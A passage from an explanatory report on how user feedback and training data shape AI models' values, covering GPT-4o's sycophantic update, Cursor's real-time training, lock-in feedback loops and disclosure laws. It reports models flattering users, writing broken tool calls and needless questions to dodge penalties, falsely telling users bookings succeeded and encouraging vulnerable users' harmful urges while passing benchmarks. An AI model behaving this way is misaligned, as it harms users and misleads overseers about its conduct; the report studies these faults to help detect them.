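$$P(\text{noise}\mid g)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,P(g\mid\text{noise})}{(1-\alpha)\,P(g\mid\text{noise})+\alpha\,P(g\mid\text{sound})}$$

Suppose 70 percent of feedback is sound and the rest is noise, and sound feedback is ten times as likely as noise to be close to the prediction. Then only about 4 percent of the close feedback is noise. If sound feedback and noise are equally likely to be far from the prediction, 30 percent of the distant feedback is noise, the same share as in the feedback overall.

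Corrections of a blind spot will usually be in the distant group. If the nephew had replied that he couldn't send the letter because an older relative had to speak first, the model probably wouldn't have predicted that rule, so a developer that kept only the close matches would discard his correction. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using distant feedback to train a separate critic, which suggests revisions without changing the main model. But they discard chats with no follow-up message, so a user who closes the window after a bad answer has no influence.

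Nie and colleagues tried five signals for Meta's characters, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only replies and thumbs-up, and only to help select example answers. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They call the use of such user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

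### The update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update combined this reward with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had developed the changes separately, and each looked beneficial by itself.

The combined model did well on most offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The company released the model, giving the good test results more weight than its testers' impressions.

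The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

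OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If user ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer's lead is

$$0.1\,(1-w)-0.4\,w=0.1-0.5\,w$$

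At a weight of 10 percent, the frank answer still scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one. At 30 percent, it scores 0.05 lower, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed. A developer could test a small weight, see no problem and then combine several changes that together pass the tipping point.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the results of a version trained without the thumbs data, so the case doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the fault. The company also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a user profile increases undeserved agreement.

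The A/B tests couldn't show the fault because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. They compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Either better answers or more flattering ones would have raised these figures, so the rise couldn't show which had happened. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The tests also ended too early to catch most of the harm, since someone the model encourages to quit a job may not regret it for months.

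The A/B test might have worked if OpenAI had asked independent judges to read conversations from both groups without knowing which model was which, or asked users a month later how the advice had turned out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice people come to regret, but less so when users never discover that the advice was bad or when their own beliefs have shifted towards the model's answers.

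OpenAI also promised to let concerns about personality and honesty block a release, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This addresses its April decision, since the testers' unease had been the only warning.

### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a much faster training loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The speed keeps the feedback relevant, because users are reacting to the version in training or one very close to it.

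In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but describe the signal as noisy and say progress requires large batches of data.

The loop also taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing the work. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model succeeds with probability *p*. The average reward for trying is

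$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

At a 20 percent chance of success, an attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call, which is discarded, earns 0. The broken call is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent. The model can learn to make broken calls without being rewarded for them, because training makes failed attempts less likely and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls, which are never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. If they also earn −1, trying is better at any chance of success above zero.

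The other fault was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. An auditor who read a few of these sessions might have called this "caution" or "humility". Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because some requests are unclear.

A better reward would count what happens after the question. If the user's reply raises the chance of success from 20 to 80 percent, the later edit earns 0.6 on average, and the question should get credit for the improvement. If the reply changes nothing, the edit still earns −0.6. Jackson and colleagues report that they changed the reward and stabilised the rate of editing, but don't describe the new formula.

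### Manipulating one user in fifty

A programmer can see that an edit is missing, but some users can't see what went wrong, and others like harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from both kinds of users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from language models playing users.

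In one set of conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged those urges. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but it picked up the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

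Assuming that everyone rewards harmful encouragement is unrealistic, so the team reduced the share of users who did to 2 percent in the therapy conversations. Their background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98 percent came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. After training, the model gave the majority appropriate answers but encouraged the vulnerable 2 percent to do harmful things.

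A model can answer each person differently, so training can raise its ratings from the majority and the minority at once. If it had to give everyone the same answer, the majority's ratings would outweigh the minority's. Instead, good feedback from independent users does little to discourage harmful answers in conversations that look different from theirs.

This kind of harm is easy to miss. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are with vulnerable users, and the model gives a harmful answer in 90 percent of those, or 1.8 percent of all conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain no harmful answer about 16 percent of the time (0.982¹⁰⁰). A standard benchmark may include no vulnerable users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2 percent vulnerable users had scores no different from the original model's on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

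The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model's written reasoning was no safeguard either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

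The study's main weakness is that it used language models to simulate vulnerable users and what they would reward. Real people may be less consistent. But the effect persisted when the background information no longer described these users as gullible, and training also made Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behave much worse. Williams and colleagues note that a trial with real people would be costly and might be unethical.

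Later work with real users confirms part of the result. Han and colleagues tested their heart-based reward live, with at least a million prompts for each version of the model. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the heart reward at a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 percent, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the team optimized too strongly for this reward, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can attract hearts without making the answer more useful. The paper's introduction reports that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but both scores fell in its offline comparisons, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

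Nie and colleagues ran week-long A/B tests on Meta's characters. Seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Engagement was also the training goal, so these tests, like OpenAI's, show that the loop achieved its goal but not that users were better off.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this kind of training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. The results from live products fit this account, since users give hearts to warm answers. These results don't show whether real models learn to single out vulnerable people, because averages over a million prompts would hide such a pattern.

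### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Cursor can then treat each attempt to cheat as a kind of bug report and use it to improve the training.

This argument is convincing for code that must run. If Composer deletes a line that the program needs, the programmer sees the program fail and probably undoes the edit. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, so the bad edit soon lowers the reward.

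Cursor's examples fit the argument less well. Broken calls and needless questions presumably annoyed users, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance, so the model could learn these tricks. Cursor's staff found the problem with the questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues also write that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but a developer still needs to find out whether the reward does capture what users want.

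A security hole can also sit unnoticed in a working program for years, and all that time the code counts as an edit that the user kept. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions, so even people whose job was to check the answers gave wrong feedback.

Cursor's argument fails more badly when the product provides comfort. A woman who asks whether her sister was wrong to miss her wedding may feel better if the assistant agrees with her. Her thumbs-up accurately records that she feels better, but it contains no information about her sister's reasons. If the sisters stop speaking, neither the woman nor the developer is likely to trace the rift to the chat.

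False beliefs are even harder for users to notice than faulty code, because no program fails when an assistant wrongly confirms a rumour. The more convincing the answer is, the less likely the user is to complain, so a successful deception leaves developers without the feedback that would have exposed it.

Cursor expects that users will soon leave agents working for hours and then judge the finished result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. Developers could get similar feedback on advice by asking people weeks later how things had turned out. The nephew, for example, could report that his uncle hadn't spoken to him since the letter arrived.

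### Warning signs and checks

The table lists signs that a model is learning to please its users or to avoid being judged. Each sign could have other causes, so the last column gives a way to check.

| Warning sign | What may be happening | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while accuracy stays flat or falls | The model has become more pleasing without becoming more useful | Have outsiders compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which |
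| The A/B test uses the same signal as the reward | The test can't tell better answers from flattering ones | Add a measure that played no part in training, and contact some users weeks later |
| Edits, refusals or questions suddenly become more or less common | One way of ending a session avoids a penalty | Write down the reward for every possible ending, including errors, questions and silence |
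| The same warm phrase appears in unrelated answers | The phrase attracts good ratings | Count repeated phrases in each version of the model |
| Average scores look good, but a few complaints are serious | The model treats some users differently | Send the same request from users who differ in only one trait |
| Experienced testers are uneasy despite good results | The tests don't cover the fault | Delay the release until someone has turned the concern into a test |

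An auditor can test whether a model targets vulnerable users by writing two versions of each of 50 requests for advice, one from a confident person with close friends and one from someone who relies on the chatbot for every decision. Some differences are appropriate, since a good adviser might be gentler with the second person. The auditor should look for changes in the substance of the advice, such as a missing warning. These 50 pairs can reveal more about targeting than thousands of randomly chosen chats, because few of those chats involve vulnerable users.

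Outsiders can run this comparison through the product itself, but they should use a new account with memory switched off. They should also record the date and time of every answer, because a model that changes every few hours may change partway through the audit. Repeating a fixed set of requests each week will show whether the model is drifting, but not why.

A developer can test whether user feedback makes a model more flattering by training two copies that differ only in whether that feedback contributes to the reward. It can also run a cheaper check before any training. The developer collects a few hundred requests in which the user is wrong, has someone write a frank and a flattering answer of similar length to each, and scores both with the planned combination of rewards. If the flattering answers tend to score higher, the developer should change how the rewards are weighted before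 users see the model.

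## Testing for a slow loop between models and their users

OpenAI saw within days that its April 2025 update flattered users. A slower loop could work by changing what users believe. Suppose an assistant tells thousands of people who are owed wages to send a firm letter. Some of them come to see this as the sensible approach and repeat it in later chats and forum posts. The developer trains the next model on that text, which now contains more support for firm letters, although nobody has found out whether the letters work. The new model recommends them more often, and more people pick up the idea.

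Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop could end in lock-in, where one belief dominates, the alternatives fade and contrary evidence no longer has much effect. They assume that models learn what their users believe, that users trust what models tell them, and that neither accounts for getting some of its own opinions back from the other.

### How an echo becomes evidence

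In the formal version, one model and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every member of the group takes a measurement with some random error. The users also receive the model's current estimate and its confidence, and the model receives theirs. Each member treats these reports as new evidence, discounted according to trust. The model's trust in each user is λ₁ and each user's trust in the model is λ₂, where 0 means ignoring a report and 1 means taking it at face value.

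An opinion needs two steps to travel from the model to the users and back. If *q_t* is the model's confidence at step *t* (the reciprocal of the variance of its estimate) and *E_t* is the contribution of the members' own measurements, then

$$q_{t+2}=E_t+(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q_t$$

Suppose there are 100 users, so *N* is 101. With both degrees of trust at 0.1, the product (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 1. With both at 0.2, the product is 4, and each round trip returns four times the model's old confidence to it. After five round trips, the earliest evidence counts 1,024 times. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the repeated evidence increasingly outweighs them.

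When the model agrees with a user, she becomes more confident because she doesn't know that its view came partly from her. Her next report is therefore more confident too, and the model treats it as new evidence and passes it on to the other 99 users.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product is above 1, the group's combined beliefs settle, with probability 1, on a value other than the true one. At 1 or below they reach the truth, although at exactly 1 the group is overconfident along the way. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for members' private estimates, which always converge on the truth, but the proof deals with the combined beliefs.)

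The group may settle on a value that is wrong but close to the true one. With a product of 4, the same equations imply that evidence arriving one round trip later ends up with a quarter of the weight, so the group's belief settles near whatever the first few rounds suggested. If 100 people made independent errors in those rounds, that belief could be quite accurate. The theorem establishes that the group stops learning, but not how wrong it will be. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same mistake, such as not knowing that in some families an older relative speaks first.

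### What could keep the product low

With a million users, even slight trust would push the product above 1. But people give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the model's trust in all its users adds up to a fixed total *c*, then λ₁ is *c*/(*N* − 1) and the product is *c*λ₂, regardless of the number of users. If *c* is 1, the loop amplifies itself only when users trust the model more than they trust themselves.

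Unequal trust can have the opposite effect. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to users who differ, provided that trust changes slowly. The product then becomes a sum, over all users, of the model's trust in each user times that user's trust in the model. Suppose trust in both directions is 0.5 for 10 of the 100 users and 0.05 for the other 90. If every user had the average trust of 0.095 in each direction, the product would be 0.9, but the sum is 2.7. This could matter in practice, since the people who rely most on a chatbot probably also supply many of its conversations.

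Models also learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and users check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues accept that both work against lock-in but leave open how strongly. In their equations, extra evidence adds to *E_t* but leaves the product unchanged, so it helps only if it makes the model rely less on users or users rely less on the model. When both degrees of trust are 0.2, users would have to cut theirs to 0.05 to bring the product down to 1. A programmer whose code keeps failing may well do that, but users seldom get such a clear signal that a model is wrong about customs and values, so the loop is more plausible for those subjects than for arithmetic.

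### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with opinions in place of numbers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an "authority" that read the group's opinions and passed back a combined one. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they clustered around 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1.

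The instructions made this outcome likely by telling the simulated people that the authority had expertise and that they must take an unambiguous stance. The group also received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether a shared belief would resist it.

Language models are unreliable stand-ins for people in such experiments. *DEBATE* (2025) reports that private opinions converged more in groups played by a small Llama model than in human groups, with scores of −0.34 and −0.10 on its measure of convergence. Simulated groups can also converge too little. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a classroom study of 20 people, in which students with and without job-hunting experience largely closed the gap in their views on AI in hiring. Most simulated versions closed only about a third as much of it.

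Experiments with groups that mix people and models have also been inconclusive. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a human-only group kept the widest range of opinions, and negative opinions disappeared from a mixed group, but each condition had only one run. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety and mixed groups balanced variety and creativity better.

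### Do people take over a model's views?

Open argument seems to change few minds. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's shifted towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user increased both shifts. If real conversations were like these debates, λ₂ would be small and the loop would fade.

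Help with writing had more effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while an assistant suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's. Few people realise that a model is steering them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The effect was probably stronger because people expect an opponent in a debate to push them, whereas a suggested phrase becomes part of their own argument.

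*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reproduced the whole loop on a small scale in the laboratory. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An AI trained on slightly biased human answers exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with it became more biased. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them. However, few people care much about the average mood of 12 faces, and people may be less willing to change their moral views.

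The evidence on wording is stronger. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that some of the words chatbots favour had become moderately more common in unscripted podcasts, but couldn't establish what would have happened without chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended) estimated this by comparing each word with a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44 percent more than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 percent of the time and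 the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 of them had noticed the pattern.

"Delve" later fell below its expected rate, after people began to associate it with AI and newer GPT models stopped overusing it. Speakers had therefore picked up the word from models, but the feedback loop ended before it could grow. Other words, such as "meticulous", have stayed common. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer independent of models, which would make human text a weaker safeguard against model collapse.

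A loop may form without changing anyone's mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays about whether money buys happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. A developer that trained on such essays would treat the model's neutrality as the writers' own opinion.

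### Does anyone discount the echo?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether people notice that a chatbot's evidence depends on what they have just told it. Their 557 participants had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. They stated a guess, received another example from the chatbot and guessed again. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9 percent did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. A participant who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 feels that the guess has been confirmed, despite having learned almost nothing.

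This supports the premise about double counting, at least within a short conversation. But across a population, Batista and Griffiths' mathematics predicts a different outcome from lock-in. If a chatbot returns each person's own guess, each person becomes surer of it, while the spread of opinions across users stays the same on average. Users' opinions move together only if the model also passes one user's views to another. An auditor who measured only the variety of opinions would therefore miss a product that made each user surer of a different mistake.

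Models can learn to discount repeated evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use records of where each report came from. After eight retellings of a single observation, their estimates had drifted 89 to 91 percent less than those of models with ordinary training for the task. But the models were given those records, and an ordinary chat log doesn't show whether a user's opinion came from another person or from an earlier version of the same model.

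### The drop in WildChat

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats, as *WildChat* (2024) describes. The data covered 837,989 conversations over about a year, of which the team removed 97,809 that looked automated. A model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the team arranged them in a tree, from broad subjects down to specific ideas. They then measured the variety of the concepts in users' messages:

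$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

|*T*| is the number of concepts in the tree, |*T_uv*| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both *u* and *v*, and 𝔼 is the average over random pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair fits into a branch of 1,000, *D* is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Unrelated concepts give a score of 1 and identical ones a score of 0.

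The main test used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The team also looked for a sudden bend in the trend whenever the site switched to a new GPT version, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches the team could test. Other measures mostly agreed, but one bent upwards at the last GPT-3.5 switch, and several of the downward bends could have been due to chance.

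A change in who was using the site could also lower variety. Suppose half the users ask about politics and half about religion, so two random users ask about different subjects 50 percent of the time. If the number of users then doubles and all the newcomers ask about politics, the figure falls to 37.5 percent, although none of the original users has changed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. In WildChat, they found that requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 percent of the total over roughly a year and a half. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) also found large differences between WildChat users grouped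 by when they joined and how much they used the site.

Qiu and colleagues anticipated this objection and followed the heaviest 1 percent of users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. Variety fell with version updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Other research on individual users doesn't clearly support the loop. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settle into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, which can happen without any retraining. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made them experiment again. Both results could be right, since Zhu and colleagues measured phrasing while Qiu and colleagues measured concepts.

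Even a real drop would leave two gaps in the argument. The measure records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so a thousand users could disagree about one election and still score low. A new version can also differ from the old one in many ways besides what it learned from recent users. If it answers questions about religion more cautiously, people may stop asking them. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred.

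### Data that would settle the matter

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Jiang and Liu warn that correlation over time doesn't prove causation, and call for repeated observation of the same people. Testing for a slow loop this way requires better logs, surveys outside the product and a comparison model.

Conversation logs need to record the date, the exact model version, a stable anonymous user ID and whether the developer later trained on the conversation. An analyst can then separate the effect of users changing their minds from the effect of new users joining. Suppose early users make up 80 percent of the total and 40 percent of them favour some policy, while 70 percent of newcomers do. A year later the groups are equal in size, and support is 42 percent among early users and still 70 percent among newcomers. Overall support has risen by 10 points,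 from 46 to 56 percent, but changes of mind account for only 1.6 of those points (the 2-point rise among early users multiplied by their original 80 percent share).

**User panels.** Logs record what people type, but a model may have helped write it. Panel members answer the same survey questions every few months without a chatbot's help, and the panel should include people who rarely use chatbots. A single survey needs about 4,800 people in each of two groups to measure the difference between them to within 2 percentage points. If the same people answer before and after, and their answers correlate at 0.8, about 1,900 per group are enough.

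The developer trains two copies of its next model, one on the latest user conversations and the other on the same amount of text from conversations that predate the previous model. It then assigns users to the copies at random. If views narrow more among users of the copy trained on the latest conversations, learning from users has contributed, but if they narrow equally in both groups, those conversations aren't the cause.

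That comparison covers only one turn of the loop. To see whether the effect reinforces itself, the developer must keep the groups separate and train each group's next model on that group's conversations. Suppose the first generation moves opinion by 1 point and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. The total shift is 1.5 points after two generations and 1.75 after three, and it never reaches 2. If each generation instead adds one and a half times as much as the one before, the total is 2.5 points after two generations and 4.75 after three. The two cases are identical after one generation, so a developer should plan for at least three.

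Only a developer can run that experiment, but outsiders can test the link from model to user. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. Half might see advice that mentions asking an older relative to step in, while the others see the usual firm letter. A survey some months later would show whether the first group had become more likely to suggest that a friend ask a relative to step in.

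## Reading what developers disclose about their data

Few outsiders can run the experiments that would trace a model's values to its training data, so an audit usually starts with what the developer has published. This may be a technical report, a model card (a short public document about a model's abilities and tests) or a legally required summary. Developers write most of these documents with copyright, privacy or performance in mind, so an auditor has to search them for facts relevant to the model's values.

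### Facts that bear on values

The facts to look for are the data sources and their proportions, the filters, the languages, the instructions to raters, the teacher models and the use of users' conversations. A statement about any of these is useful only if it rules something out. "We use licensed data" rules out very little, because almost every large developer could write it. If a developer writes that it added 4 billion tokens from three named regional newspapers during midtraining, an auditor can read those newspapers and see how they write about tenants or strikes.

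Proportions are easy to misjudge, because developers often give sizes in broad ranges. If source *i* has *n_i* tokens and the model reads it *r_i* times, its share of the training text is

$$h_i=\frac{r_i\,n_i}{\sum_j r_j\,n_j}$$

Suppose a summary gives 1 to 10 billion tokens for a licensed archive and 1 to 10 trillion for everything else. If the developer trains the model on everything once, the archive's share could range from 0.01 to 1 percent. If the developer uses the archive seven times, as Olmo 3's developer did with the best web pages, the share could reach 6.5 percent. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 1 percent of the text was enough to strongly change a model's choices, so an auditor can't tell from these ranges whether the archive matters.

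The other facts need similar detail. A list of supported languages doesn't show how much text in each language the model was trained on. "Filtered for safety" doesn't show what the filter removed along with the harmful text. "Human feedback" could mean doctors writing example answers or users pressing a thumbs-up button. A statement that covers all of a company's products doesn't show what data went into any one of them. A developer may have used distillation even if the document doesn't mention it.

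### Less disclosure than before

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, scored 14 each. Researchers were still using this edition in October 2026.

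Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The team also had to gather the evidence itself for six companies, whereas every company had submitted a report in 2024. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

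Only 20 of the 100 indicators concern training data, so a company could score 80 without disclosing anything about its data. An auditor of values should read the answers to those 20 instead of the total score. They cover, among other things, the main sources of licensed and synthetic data and the instructions given to people who produce data.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) looked only at pretraining, checking the official documents for 41 open-weight and open-data models against 24 of the index's indicators. The models met 8.9 of the 24 on average. The 14 open-data models averaged 16.1, and the other 27, most of which were trained on secret data, averaged 5.2. Nearly all the documents gave the size of the corpus, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by topic and two by language, so an auditor usually can't find out which topics make up most of a model's training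 data.

Newer models often come with less information than older ones. In 24 comparisons between a release and the next one in the same family, Islam and Zaman found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The score can also hold steady or rise when useful information has been lost. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each. The Llama 3.1 report scored 8, up from 6 for Llama 2, because it described data cleaning better, but it didn't bring back the breakdown by named source, so the first report is still more useful to someone auditing a model's values.

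An auditor should fill such a gap with the older model's report only if the developer has stated that the information still applies to the new model, because the developer may have dropped a forum or doubled the share of code between the two releases. Islam and Zaman followed this rule when they gave credit for earlier information.

A developer can score low in this audit without hiding its data. The criteria are strict, with no credit for partial information. No model met the criterion for external access to data, including the 14 open-data models, all of which met a separate criterion for making the data replicable. The audit also excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude. It doesn't cover post-training for any model, so it doesn't measure how openly developers describe the example answers, ratings and rewards they use there. These can change a model's values with far less data than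 pretraining uses.

### What California and the EU require

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law's text, *Civil Code section 3111* on Public.Law, covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and requires the developer to post a summary before each new release or substantial modification. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

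The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the types of data or labels, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Others cover copyright, personal information and the dates of collection. The topics on labels and cleaning are the most relevant to a model's values. For synthetic data, the developer only has to disclose whether it used any, and explaining its purpose is optional. The list doesn't expressly include the teacher model, the share of each language or the instructions to raters.

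AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law will likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce compliance. *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to advise tenants may therefore have to publish a summary of its own data, and that data could affect the advice more than the original corpus does.

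The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

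Developers fill in a template from the Commission, where they name large public datasets, the websites that supplied the most text and the models that wrote any synthetic data, and disclose their use of user data. The list of websites is especially useful because an auditor can compare it with ratings of press freedom or of partisan audiences. But a large developer has to list only the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, so a small site such as a village newsletter is unlikely to appear. The template doesn't require each source's share or the instructions to raters. Developers also report the total amount of text in one of three bands, and the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens", would cover both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 60 trillion.

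### What real summaries tell an auditor

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems as a group. Their training data comes from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic generation, and amounts to "trillions of tokens". OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra covers a single model and is more informative. Inflection AI, which wants its models to have emotional intelligence, also published a summary for California, the *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025).

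| Statement in a summary | What an auditor learns | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, California: users and human trainers provide or generate some of the data | People other than web authors influenced the systems | Which group supplied the ratings, and for which model? |
| OpenAI, EU: the company didn't make GPT-6 Astra by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model | Training didn't start from an earlier model's parameters | What did earlier models write for it, and under what instructions? |
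| Inflection AI: some datasets contain "synthetic distilled data" | The company used another model's outputs | Which model was the teacher, and how did it do on the same value tests? |
| Inflection AI: the data helps to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)" | The company wanted a particular manner as well as correct answers | Who decided which answers were emotionally intelligent? |

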